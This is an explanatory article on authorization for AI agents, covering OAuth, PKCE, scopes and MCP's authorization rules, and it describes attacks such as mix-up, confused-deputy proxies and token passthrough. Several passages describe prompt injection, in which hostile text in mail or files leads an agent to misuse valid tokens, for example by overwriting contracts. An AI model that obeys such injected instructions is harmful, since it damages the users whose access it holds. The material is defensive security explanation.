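# How AI agents are authorized to use tools, websites and passwords

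## How a program is given authority to act for a person

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for a user. An agent asked to move a dentist's appointment or pay an invoice has to use the user's accounts with other companies, and those companies need a way to tell that the user has agreed. Agents get access to these accounts in three main ways. Some use tool connections such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Some work through a web browser where the user is already signed in. Others sign in through a password manager, which supplies the user's password when a site asks for it.

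AI agents get their authority through older methods, namely passwords, browser sessions, and the OAuth standard, which lets a user give one application access to an account at another service without sharing the password. Engineers designed these methods mostly for programs whose makers had decided in advance what the programs would do.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for instance by checking a password or a fingerprint. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they fail in different ways. A service can correctly identify an agent, and the agent can hold valid credentials, even though nobody gave it authority for that particular request.

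*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the version of OAuth in general use. Its successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), adds more than a decade of security corrections but is still a draft, which the working group planned to send to the internet standards body's steering group in December 2026. OAuth deals only with authorization, so developers who need to confirm a user's identity are supposed to add OpenID Connect, a separate standard that builds on OAuth. Many instead use the access they have to look up a user identifier and treat the result as proof of who is there. Hardt and colleagues warn that the standard doesn't cover this practice and that the user may never have considered it.

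### One approval, step by step

OAuth has four roles. When a scheduling application needs to read a person's Google Calendar, the person is the *resource owner*, the application is the *client*, and the Google service that holds the calendar is the *resource server*. Google's sign-in and approval service is the *authorization server*, which prompts the person for approval and issues access tokens. An access token is a string that lets whoever presents it use a service within stated limits.

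Before any user turns up, the application's maker registers it with Google, receives an identifier for it, and files the web address to which browsers should return after an approval. Then:

1. The user clicks a button to connect the calendar. The application sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with the application's identifier, the return address and the permissions it requests.
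2. The authorization server signs the user in and shows an approval screen with those permissions. The user types the password, if at all, on Google's page, so the application never sees it.
3. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the return address with an *authorization code*. Hardt recommends that the code expire within ten minutes. It works once, and if anyone presents it a second time the server must refuse and should cancel the tokens it issued for that code.
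4. The application sends the code straight to the authorization server, outside the browser, and receives an access token in return.
5. The application attaches the token to each calendar request. The resource server checks the token and answers.

The browser carries a short-lived code instead of the token because web addresses end up in histories and logs, where a token would be recorded too.

Thieves went after the code as well. On a phone, more than one app could register for the same kind of return address, so a malicious app could put itself in line to catch a code meant for an honest one and trade it for a token. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, list a fair number of conditions the attack needs, and add that it had nonetheless turned up in the wild. Their answer was PKCE (pronounced "pixy"), a one-time secret that makes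 a stolen code useless. At the start of each approval the application generates a random string, the code verifier, and keeps it. What it sends in step 1 is a scrambled version, the code challenge:

`code challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code verifier))`

Any computer can calculate the SHA-256 hash of an input, but none can feasibly recover the input from the hash. BASE64URL writes the hash in characters that are safe in a web address. In step 4, the application sends the verifier along with the code. The server applies SHA-256 and BASE64URL to the verifier, compares the result with the challenge from step 1, and refuses the request if they differ. A thief who has the code and has seen the challenge still lacks the verifier. If the verifier is made from 32 random bytes, as Sakimura and colleagues recommend, the thief would have to guess it from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. PKCE began as an add-on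 for phone and desktop apps, and the OAuth 2.1 draft now requires it with only a narrow exception.

PKCE proves that the program redeeming a code is the one that started the approval, but it does not establish whether that program deserves the user's trust.

### How far the token reaches, and for how long

A scope is a named permission attached to a token. Google Calendar's broadest scope lets an application see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access. Narrower scopes let it only view events or, according to Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference page for programmers, only see the user's availability. OAuth defines no scopes of its own, so each service writes its own list, and a user can limit an application only as finely as that list allows.

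The calendar software company Cronofy asks for full access to users' Google calendars because its product creates calendars and sets the web link on an event, and Google allows those operations only under the full-access scope. The approval screen therefore lists permanent deletion of calendars among the things Cronofy will be able to do. Cronofy tells customers that it has no code that can delete a calendar. That may well be true, but then the user has granted a power the product doesn't use. The token would still permit deletion, so only the way Cronofy wrote its software protects the calendars.

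Good practice is to limit the access a program receives. Google advises developers to request a scope only when the app needs it. An app that saves events, for example, should not request calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar". Users can also grant some of the requested permissions and withhold others, and the application must then switch off the features that depend on the missing ones. A token for the calendar doesn't give access to the address book. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends audience binding, in which the authorization server issues a token for one named service, or a small set where one isn't feasible, and each service must refuse tokens not meant for it.

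These limits matter because the usual access token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds it. More secure tokens work only for a sender that can also prove it holds a secret key. Lodderstedt and colleagues and the OAuth 2.1 draft both recommend these tokens but do not require them.

Access tokens are also limited in time. The sample token in Hardt's 2012 text lasts one hour. An application that needs the calendar for longer can receive a *refresh token*, a second credential that it sends only to the authorization server, which exchanges it for new access tokens without the user seeing. One approval can therefore become a standing grant, which stays in force after the task it was given for. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a server that keeps extending a refresh token as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, a program that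 checks a calendar every morning keeps its access indefinitely after a single approval. Other policies can end access unexpectedly. Google allows each application 100 refresh tokens per user account, and issuing another cancels the oldest without warning.

An application may also have more access than the latest approval screen shows. Hardt and colleagues allow an authorization server either to limit a new grant to what the user just approved or to add the scopes the user previously approved for the same application. A server may also skip the approval screen on later visits. The user can revoke the application's access without changing the password or affecting any other application.

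### Lending a password, a key or a signed-in browser

OAuth's designers wanted to replace the simpler practice of giving another program the user's password. Hardt and colleagues list several problems with that practice. The program has to store the password, usually in readable form. It can do everything the account can do for as long as the password lasts. The user can't cut off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposes the account and whatever else the user protects with the same password.

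OAuth itself long allowed a form of password sharing. In 2012 Hardt let an application collect the user's password and exchange it for a token, if trust was high and no other method was available. Lodderstedt and colleagues now forbid this, and OAuth 2.1 removes it. They warn that even when the application is honest, the password can leak from more places and users learn to type it where they shouldn't. The method also wasn't designed to work with two-factor sign-in.

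An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account holder, who pastes it into the program that needs it. The program doesn't receive the account password, and the holder can cancel the key without changing that password. Some services also let the holder restrict what a key can do. But typically no approval screen names the program that will use the key, and many keys work until someone cancels them.

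In the remaining method, the program controls a browser where the person is already signed in, so no credential has to be handed over. When a person signs in to a website, the site usually stores a cookie, a small string, in the browser, which returns it with every later request. This creates a signed-in session, in which the website treats that browser as the user. Because the program's requests carry the same cookie as the person's, it can do whatever the person could do on the site, except where the site requires the password or a second factor again. There is no list of scopes to limit the program and no separate token to revoke. The advantage of this method is that it works on any site a person can use, including the many that never built an OAuth interface.

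In step 2 of the OAuth process above, the authorization server may accept an existing session instead of requiring a new sign-in. A program that controls a signed-in browser could then, in principle, reach the approval screen and press the button itself, even though the screen is designed for a person to read. This would produce a token that remains valid after the session ends.

### What changes when a model picks the actions

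The scheduling application does what its programmers wrote. In an agent, the model reads the user's request, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again, without a sequence written in advance. Cronofy's defence that no code for deleting calendars exists would not apply to an agent with the same full-access token and a general-purpose calendar tool. If the token permits deletion and the tool can carry it out, the model may choose to delete a calendar. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should check authority at each attempted action instead of relying on a broad credential from the start, which raises the question of who or what does the checking.

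Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties involved in layers: the user, the operator that configures the agent and supplies its credentials, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services they access. Interests and rules can differ at every layer. A user may request something the operator forbids, and an operator may offer tools that the user has no right to use. The service also has its own terms. The model's choices depend on its training and the text it receives, so they may not match what any of the other parties intended.

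Prompt injection is text in a page, message or tool result that an AI model treats as an instruction. An agent that summarises a mailbox reads messages from anyone who has the address, and if one contains wording that the model treats as a command, the agent may carry it out with the user's own access. Every check in the OAuth sequence still passes, because the token is genuine and the scope covers the action. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorization and don't rely on model training alone to prevent it. They would have systems track who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. OAuth's tokens and scopes cover only the first of these. A mailbox would appear in both records, as something the user allowed the agent to read and as a source nobody vouched for.

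Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The customers' billing file was in the same directory. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to that file because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the billing data was lost.

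Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output had been correct until someone added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare's engineers tried adding a command to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, objects that each identify a particular file and carry permission to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

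AI agents face a problem close to that of Hardy's compiler, but capabilities are a less complete remedy for them. The compiler followed its code exactly, and the error was in which authority the system applied. With an agent, a stranger's text can change which action the agent chooses. A capability for one calendar would keep the agent out of the mailbox, which is a valuable protection, but it wouldn't stop a hostile invitation from leading the agent to wreck that calendar.

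### Five questions for every design

The designs for agent access differ in their parts but can all face the same questions.

- **Who grants access?** In the calendar example it is the user. It can also be an employer, or the website that decides whether to admit agents at all.
- **What carries the grant?** It may be a token, a key, a password or a cookie, and the answer determines what a thief gains by copying it.
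- **What limits it, and who enforces the limit?** Under OAuth the resource server has to enforce the scopes. A limit that exists only in the application's code, like Cronofy's, depends on that code.
- **Who is assumed honest?** Engineers call the answer a threat model, a statement of what is protected, against whom, and who is assumed honest. Lodderstedt and colleagues plan for attackers who run websites and register OAuth applications of their own, who control the network, who can read the approval messages, or who have got hold of a token. A stranger whose text steers an honest application into misusing its own valid token is not on the list, though they do tell implementers to consider every type of attacker their own setting may hold.
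- **What do the makers declare out of bounds?** Hardt and colleagues exclude, among other things, how the user signs in and whether the authorization server verifies the identity of an application or of the company that runs it. Somebody still has to do both.

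## MCP: the user approves each connection

An MCP connection joins an *MCP client*, the part of an AI application that makes requests, to an *MCP server*, the program that offers tools and responds to those requests. A file-storage company, for example, might run a server with tools for searching, reading and saving a customer's files. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and the current version, 2026-07-28, is named for its release date. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of that version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. Automated builds presumably account for many of those downloads, so the number of people who have connected anything is unknown.

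OAuth suited the scheduling application and Google Calendar because the application's maker had chosen Google and registered there in advance. MCP users, by contrast, commonly paste a server's address into an AI application whose maker may never have heard of that server, which could use any of an unlimited number of authorization servers. *Client Registration*, an August 2025 blog post from Model Context Protocol, acknowledges that this goes against the usual OAuth pattern because the user, rather than the developer, picks the service.

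The case for keeping OAuth anyway rests largely on experience. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that engineers worked out years ago how a client finds the right authorization server, how it checks which server answered, and how a program can keep working after the user has left. Many companies already run systems that do this. If the storage company used a protocol invented for agents, it would have to solve the same problems again and maintain a second system alongside its existing sign-in system.

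MCP uses OAuth and has the user approve each server separately, so connecting the file store gives the agent no access to a mailbox. Audience binding also ties each token to one server, so a copy won't work at any other. This matters more for MCP than for Google Calendar because someone who has connected a dozen MCP servers has given tokens to a dozen companies or hobbyists, and probably hasn't looked closely at most of them. If one operator turns out to be dishonest, it should not be able to use its token to get into the other eleven servers.

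### From a refused request to a working token

Suppose a user pastes the address of the storage company's MCP server into a desktop AI application. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the core page of the current rules, the connection then goes as follows:

1. The client sends a request with no token. The server refuses it with status code 401, "unauthorized". In the refusal it can give the address of a description of itself, and it should name the scope the request needs, here `files:read`.
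2. The client fetches that description, which must name at least one authorization server. If the refusal gave no address, the client tries fixed locations on the server's site.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's own description, which lists its addresses for approvals and tokens and gives its *issuer*, the identifier by which clients know it.
4. The client obtains a client identifier for use with that authorization server, unless it has one already.
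5. The client generates a PKCE secret, records the issuer, and opens the user's browser at the approval page. The request carries the code challenge, the scopes and a `resource` parameter containing the MCP server's address.
6. The user signs in and approves. The browser returns to the client with an authorization code and, normally, the issuer's identifier, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
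7. The client sends the code, the PKCE verifier and the `resource` parameter to the authorization server, which returns an access token and perhaps a refresh token.
8. The client repeats its original request with the token attached. The MCP server checks that the authorization server issued the token for it, and answers.

Most of this repeats the calendar example. The new parts let a client and server find each other without prior arrangement, which adds some risk. In steps 2 and 3, the client follows addresses supplied by a server that nobody has vouched for. A hostile server could send the client to a machine inside the user's company network that the client can reach but outsiders can't. *Security Best Practices*, the Model Context Protocol maintainers' guide for developers, therefore recommends that clients require encrypted connections and refuse private network addresses.

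A hostile site could also pose as someone else's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer named in a server's description to be identical to the one the client used to look up that description. If an attacker's site hosts a description that names an honest company's issuer, the two don't match and the client must discard the description.

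The comparison in step 6 guards against a *mix-up attack*. An AI application may deal with many authorization servers, one of which may belong to an attacker. If the attacker can make the client misidentify which server issued an authorization code, the client may send a legitimate server's code to the attacker. PKCE does little to prevent this, because the client would send the verifier along with the code. The client must therefore check that the issuer in the response exactly matches the one in its record, including any trailing slash, before it sends the code anywhere. If they don't match, the client must not display any error message that came with the response, since an attacker might have written it.

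The protection still has a gap because an authorization server *should* return its issuer but doesn't have to. If the issuer is missing, the client rejects the response only when the server's description lists the issuer as included. Otherwise, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the issuer compulsory in a later version. Until then, the protection depends on how up to date each authorization server is.

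Audience binding also depends on the authorization server. The client must send the `resource` parameter to every authorization server, including those that ignore it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the parameter only binds a token to one destination "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". The MCP server must reject any token that doesn't name it, unless it can verify in some other way that the token was meant for it. If the storage company's authorization server ignores the parameter, the company has to upgrade that server or build its own check, because checking that a token is genuine and unexpired isn't enough. A hurried developer might do neither, and the connection would still appear to work.

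When both sides implement it correctly, audience binding prevents a token issued for one server from being used at another. A thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was issued for, because these are ordinary bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. To limit that damage, the rules state that authorization servers should keep access tokens short-lived. For clients that can't keep a secret, including most desktop applications, they must also replace the refresh token each time it is used.

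### How an unknown client identifies itself

Step 4 has caused the maintainers more trouble than its place in the list suggests. Before an authorization server can show an approval page, it needs a name to put on the page and a return address for the code. The current rules allow three ways to supply them, which Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) ranks in this order:

| Method | Where the identifier comes from | What the authorization server stores | When the client uses it |
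|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The application's maker, or the user, registers by hand beforehand | A record made in advance | First, if the client already has an identifier |
| Client ID metadata document | The maker publishes a small file on the web, and the file's address is the identifier | Nothing permanent, though it may keep a temporary copy of the file | Second, if the authorization server supports it |
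| Dynamic registration | The authorization server issues one automatically when the client asks | Typically a new record for each installation | Last, for older authorization servers |

If all three fail, the client asks the user to type in the details, which few users will know how to find.

Pre-registration works well between large companies that know of each other, but AI applications can't each register with every authorization server. The maintainers therefore based the first versions of MCP's OAuth rules on dynamic registration, an existing OAuth extension that lets a client register itself through an open address. Users didn't see this step, but the August 2025 post lists complaints about it from the people who ran authorization servers.

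Someone who uses Claude Desktop on a Windows machine and then on a Mac creates two registrations. With many users, these add up, so an administrator may find hundreds or thousands of records for one program, with no good way to allow or block it as a whole. The database can grow without limit, and anyone can write to it without signing in, so an attacker can try to flood it. Deleting an old record also removes the return address the authorization server uses to reach the client, so the server can't safely tell the client that its identifier has expired.

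A metadata document removes most of this. The file contains at least the client's identifier, its name and its permitted return addresses. When a request arrives, the authorization server fetches the file and checks that the identifier in it exactly matches the address the file came from, and that the return address in the request is one of those permitted. All copies of an application share one identifier, which doesn't expire and works at any authorization server that supports the method. The social network Bluesky was already using the scheme. Parecki (2025), a co-author of both the proposal and the OAuth 2.1 draft, notes that IndieAuth, a sign-in system for personal websites, has done something similar for more than a decade.

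The maintainers treat impersonation as a separate problem from storage and expiry, which are operational. Under dynamic registration, a malicious program could register as "Claude Desktop", and the approval page would show that name. It can do much the same with a metadata document, because whoever publishes the file chooses the name in it. But the publisher can't freely choose the domain that hosts the file. The adopted proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Enable URL-based Client Registration*, bases trust on that domain, and an authorization server may keep a list of domains it accepts. The server must also show the user the host name in the return address, which helps users who read host names and know which one to expect.

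It helps much less with desktop applications, which usually receive the code at `localhost`, a name that means "this computer". Any program on the computer can listen there, so a malicious one can present the legitimate application's metadata document, with the right domain, and wait for the code. The attacker first has to get the user to run the malicious program, which is harder than getting someone to click a link but does happen. Authorization servers should show an extra warning when a client lists only `localhost` addresses. The August post proposed a stronger measure, a short-lived statement that the application's maker signs for each approval to vouch for the program. Beyond that, it proposed checks by the operating system itself. The current rules leave such measures optional.

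Metadata documents also mean that the authorization server must now fetch a file from an address that a stranger supplied. It faces the same risk as the client does during discovery and needs the same precautions about private networks. The IETF still labels the November 2026 text of the underlying standard, IETF's *CIMD* (2026), as work in progress.

The maintainers judged that dynamic registration, though a finished standard, didn't fit. They preferred an unfinished standard and formally deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026. It still works, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between any feature's deprecation and its removal.

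### How the rules changed from 2024 to 2026

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization protocol. Its specification called for makers of AI applications to get the user's consent before running a tool, but stated that the protocol could not enforce this.

The March rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) added OAuth to MCP, required PKCE for every client, and strongly recommended dynamic registration. They also allowed the MCP server to act as its own authorization server, and their worked example assumed that it did. This was convenient for a hobby project but a nuisance for a company with an existing sign-in system, because the developer of a file-search tool was now responsible for signing users in and issuing tokens. The rules let an MCP server send users to an outside sign-in service, but the server then had to issue its own tokens and keep them synchronized with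 the outside ones.

The June revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) separated the two jobs. An MCP server became an OAuth resource server, which receives and checks tokens, while an authorization server deals with users. Parecki (2025) began a same-day summary of the change with the point that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle sign-in. The client now needs steps 2 and 3 because approvals may happen at a different address from the MCP server's. The same revision required the `resource` parameter and the audience check.

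In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules made metadata documents the recommended method, reduced dynamic registration to an option, and set out how a client requests more scopes partway through its work. The 2026 version added the issuer check. It also tied a client's stored registration to the authorization server that issued it, so a client can't present one server's credentials to another.

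Tabata describes the 2026 changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, which seems right. Each revision defined more precisely which parties are communicating, but none addressed what the model does once it has a token.

### A refused write and a growing token

The user with the file store first asks the agent to summarise some contracts. The server refuses the client's initial request and specifies the `files:read` scope. The client then requests only that scope, the user approves it, and the resulting token lets the client read files.

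The user then asks the agent to save the summary next to the contracts. The client calls the saving tool with the same token. This time the server refuses with status code 403, "forbidden", together with the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope it wants, `files:write`. The client combines that with the scopes it requested before:

`{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}`

The symbol ∪ means union, everything in either set. The client sends the user back to the approval page with both scopes, receives a new token and retries the save. The maintainers call this *step-up authorization* and say clients should stop after a few attempts.

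If the client had requested `files:write` alone, it might have received a token that could save files but not read them. The next request for a summary would then fail, the client would ask for `files:read`, and the user could keep having to approve one scope and then the other. In November 2025 the maintainers recommended that the server prevent this by listing the old scopes along with the new one. The current rules instead make the client, which has the record of what it asked for, responsible for combining the scopes. The server need only list the scopes the present request requires, but it should list them all at once so that one action doesn't lead to a series of approvals.

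The union keeps everything working, but it also means the token's authority can grow and never shrink. Each step-up requests every scope requested so far, plus those named in the latest refusal. The agent that saved one summary on Monday can still write files on Tuesday, when the user only wants to look something up. The flow has no step where the client gives up a scope after finishing a task. With a refresh token, the write permission could last for months. Tabata notes that agents often work long after the user's last involvement, which is a good reason to issue refresh tokens, but it also means there may be nobody around to notice the accumulated permissions.

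A detail in the step-up instructions makes the accumulation a little worse, because the client combines the new scopes with those it previously *requested*. Elsewhere, the same page refers to scopes previously *granted*. These differ when a user has approved some permissions and withheld others. A client that follows the step-up instructions literally will show the user a refused permission again on the next approval page. The developers' guide does tell clients to remember recent refusals, but only to prevent endless loops.

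Asking for every permission at the start would be worse still. The Model Context Protocol guide gives the example of a thief who finds a token in a log file. If the client had asked for every scope the server offers, the thief could reach files, databases and administrative functions, and the user couldn't cancel the token without interrupting all the work that depends on it. Long lists of permissions also lead some users to decline the whole connection. The guide recommends starting with low-risk scopes for reading and asking for more when an action needs it. Users can also understand a request for permission to save files more easily when it appears just as the agent tries to save one, rather than a week earlier.

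How well this works depends on the server. If its first refusal names no scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The November 2025 text explains that a general-purpose AI application doesn't know enough about each service to choose. The maintainers intend the published list to be minimal, and their guide describes publishing every scope and using catch-all scopes such as `full-access` as common mistakes. A user who connects to a server with these mistakes may therefore grant full access at the first connection, even if the client follows the rules.

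Even a carefully designed server may define broad scopes. The user in the example agreed to have one summary saved, but if `files:write` covers the whole store, the token also allows the agent to overwrite the contracts. A client could request a narrower token for each task, since the guide says servers should accept tokens with reduced scopes, but the rules don't require clients to do so.

### When a proxy mistakes one approval for another

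The maintainers describe a modern confused deputy, a relative of Hardy's compiler, in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the latest edition of the guide. It concerns *proxy servers*, MCP servers that pass requests on to a service run by another company. Suppose a small firm runs an MCP server for a calendar service it doesn't own. The trouble requires four conditions at once:

- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the calendar company, whichever AI application a request came from.
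- AI applications can register with the proxy dynamically, and each receives its own identifier.
- After the first approval, the calendar company's authorization server leaves a cookie in the user's browser and skips the approval page from then on.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each AI application before it forwards the request.

Once a user has connected an honest application through this proxy, the calendar company treats the user as having approved the proxy. An attacker can then register another application with the proxy and lure the user into following a link. The calendar company recognises the proxy's identifier, finds the cookie and skips the approval page. The proxy treats this as the user's consent and sends an authorization code to the attacker's application, which can now use the calendar as the user.

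The usual defences don't stop this attack. PKCE doesn't help because the attacker's program started the approval. The audience check passes because the token is meant for the proxy. The calendar company's record correctly shows that the user approved the proxy, but the user never approved the attacker's application, and only the proxy could have requested that approval.

To fix this, the proxy must keep a list of the applications each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the calendar company. If the application isn't on the list, the proxy shows its own approval page with the application's name, the calendar permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code. If the proxy stores the user's approval in a cookie, the cookie must name the application, because recording only that the user has consented would recreate the original fault. The proxy must also prevent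 other websites from embedding the approval page, because they could trick users into approving an application without realizing it.

The user therefore sees two approval pages, which is less convenient than one, so a developer may be tempted to leave one out. The maintainers have deprecated dynamic registration, but they note that the attack still applies to proxies that support it. Moving to metadata documents would not obviously prevent the attack, because an attacker can publish a metadata document as easily as register. A proxy that accepts documents from any domain still needs to ask the user about each application.

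### Why a server may not pass the token on

The lazy way for a proxy to get access to the calendar is *token passthrough*, in which the MCP server accepts whatever token the client sends and forwards it to the calendar company without checking that it was issued for the MCP server. This saves the developer a second OAuth connection and works in a demonstration, but the maintainers have banned it since June 2025.

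The ban follows from audience binding. If a token works at both the MCP server and the calendar company, a thief who gets it from one can use it at the other. A thief who already has a calendar token could also send requests through the MCP server, which would relay them without checking them. The calendar company's logs might then show the wrong program as the source of those requests, which would make the theft harder to investigate. Limits on how often a program may call the service can fail for the same reason, if they depend on knowing which program is calling.

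The rules require two tokens instead. The client holds one that is valid only at the MCP server. The MCP server acts as an OAuth client itself and gets the other from the calendar company's authorization server. Each company can then see who is calling it and block that caller.

This arrangement still leaves the second token with the MCP server. A popular proxy may hold calendar tokens for thousands of users, and the binding on the clients' tokens does not protect the calendar tokens. How the proxy stores them and what scope it requests are between the proxy and the calendar company, so the user's protection depends on what the calendar company's scopes allow and how well the proxy secures its database.

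### What the rules assume and leave out

MCP's maintainers have written authorization rules that defend at least partly against several attacks. An MCP server may try to reuse a token elsewhere or send the client to a dangerous address. An authorization server may try to collect codes that belong to another authorization server, and a client may give a false name. The maintainers assume that the user reads the approval page and judges it sensibly, that the authorization server the client ends up with is sound, and that an approved client uses its token for the user's purposes.

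Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP tutorial strongly recommends it for servers that handle personal data such as email, or whose owners need a record of who did what. A server that only publishes train times can reasonably skip it. The protocol doesn't require authorization even for a server that gives access to a mailbox, and without it, any client that can reach the server can use it. Companies that want control over connections can adopt an extension under which the employer, rather than each user, approves them.

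The flow also applies only to servers that the client reaches over the web. Many MCP servers are programs that run on the user's computer. The AI application starts the server and exchanges messages with it through *standard input and output*, the channels by which one program feeds text to another. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that the application and server don't authenticate to each other. If the local server needs access to an outside service, under the rules it should take credentials from its *environment*, a set of named values that a program receives when it starts. These credentials are often an API key that the user pasted into a settings file.

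None of the eight steps protects such a key, and MCP doesn't tie it to one server. The reason for the exemption is sound but limited. A program the user has chosen to run normally already has the user's own access to the computer, so an approval page between it and the AI application would protect very little. The MCP maintainers' security policy therefore treats attacks between the two ends of a local connection as a consequence of intended behaviour rather than as vulnerabilities.

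The important decision for a local server is therefore whether to install it. An application that offers one-click installation must show the exact command in full before running it, and must warn that it runs code on the user's machine. This protects people who can read such commands, but most people can't, and they will decide based on how much they want the tool. The guide also recommends, but does not require, running local servers in a *sandbox*, a restricted space with limited access to files and the network. This would protect people who can't judge the command.

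The largest omission is that these rules don't limit what the model does with a permission once the user has approved it. If a prompt injection in one of the contracts leads the model to overwrite the others, the rules give the server no grounds to refuse, because the user approved `files:write` on Monday to save a summary. The server could still ask the user first, since the 2026 version gives tools a standard way to request confirmation during a call. In the announcement of that version, the database company Supabase said it planned to use this before running queries that delete data. Each server's developer decides which actions require confirmation.

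According to a Model Context Protocol page on how its working groups divide their work, security decisions made while an agent is running are mainly the job of *interceptors*, components that inspect messages between client and server. A separate group is responsible for interceptors.

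## Enterprise MCP: the employer approves the connections

If the file store is used for work, the contracts in it belong to the employer, but under MCP's standard flow the employee decides which AI application may read them. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension, gives that decision to the employer. An administrator approves a server once in the company's *identity provider*, the system that signs staff in to applications. The server is then already connected when employees in the right groups log in. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed the scheme in June 2025, and the MCP maintainers declared it stable on 18 June 2026.

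*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), Model Context Protocol's announcement of the stable version, lists three problems with leaving approval to individuals. Each employee has to connect each server by hand. Security staff can't apply one policy and have no central record of who connected what. Nothing stops someone from linking a personal account to a work tool. Tabata and Obuchi (2026), in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, add that people who constantly see approval screens start approving them blindly. If so, the standard flow, which relies on users reading those screens, is weakest in companies with many tools.

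Most of the evidence that approvals slow adoption is testimony from companies that sell or use the feature. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an engineer at the finance company Ramp says that new hires had to work through a queue of approvals before the change, and that 2,000 employees were connected without any approvals after it. At the database company Supabase, only a customer's organization owners could previously authorize the connection to Claude.

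### One employee's login

The scheme relies on *single sign-on*, in which many applications accept a login from the same identity provider. Both the AI application and the file store must already accept logins from the employer's identity provider. The provider can then issue a short-lived signed statement, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), that identifies the employee to the file store. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft standard, defines the ID-JAG. The general pattern, which also works outside MCP, is called Cross App Access, the name the identity company Okta uses for its product.

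Suppose a new employee opens Claude at a company that uses Okta and the file store:

1. The employee signs in to Claude through Okta, with a second factor if the company requires one. Claude receives an ID token, which is a signed statement of who signed in, and usually a refresh token.
2. When the employee needs the file store, Claude sends one of those tokens to Okta and requests an ID-JAG. The request names the file store's authorization server and usually the MCP server and scopes as well.
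3. Okta checks that it issued the token to Claude and that the token is still valid. It then applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on the employee's groups and role. Okta can refuse, or grant fewer scopes than Claude requested.
4. Claude sends the ID-JAG to the file store's authorization server and proves its own identity there. The server checks the ID-JAG, finds the employee's account and returns an access token.
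5. Claude calls the MCP server with that token, as in the standard flow.

After step 1 the employee sees nothing. No browser window opens, and no page asks for approval.

In step 4, the authorization server makes several checks on the ID-JAG. The signature must come from an identity provider that this customer registered, since a valid signature from another company's provider proves nothing about this customer's staff. The ID-JAG must name this authorization server as its only audience, so the file store can't take an ID-JAG it received and redeem it at a mail service. It must also name the client presenting it and must not have expired. A type label distinguishes it from an ordinary ID token, which a client might otherwise submit in its place.

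The server still doesn't have to grant the access the ID-JAG describes. Parecki and colleagues let it narrow the scopes or refuse the request under its own policy. Atlassian's Rovo MCP server accepts ID-JAGs, but Atlassian treats the identity provider's approval as permission to consider the request and decides for itself which token to issue.

Matching an employee to the right account can be difficult because the file store may have only their email address, not Okta's identifier for them. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the extension's documentation page, recommends matching on the identity provider's identifier and falling back to email for older accounts. But if the company has given a former employee's address to a new hire, an email match could open the former employee's account. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), a guide from a company that sells sign-in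 software, warns that account-takeover bugs arise from such conflicts and that the specification leaves each server to resolve them.

Audience binding has a gap here too, because the extension requires the authorization server to restrict the access token to the MCP server named in the ID-JAG, but the ID-JAG doesn't have to name one. Anthropic tells developers to accept requests without the name because some identity provider configurations can't pass it on. WorkOS advises developers to either choose a default destination for such requests or reject them.

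### Which products support it

A connection works only if the identity provider, the client and the server all support the extension. According to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026), the extension became generally available in Claude on 24 August 2026 for customers on the Team and Enterprise plans. It covers Claude's chat application, Claude Code and Cowork. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has offered a preview since June.

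Seven services supported the extension at its June launch: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Datadog, Notion and Slack joined in August, and WorkOS listed Exa, Miro and Zoom as coming soon. Exa has since published setup instructions.

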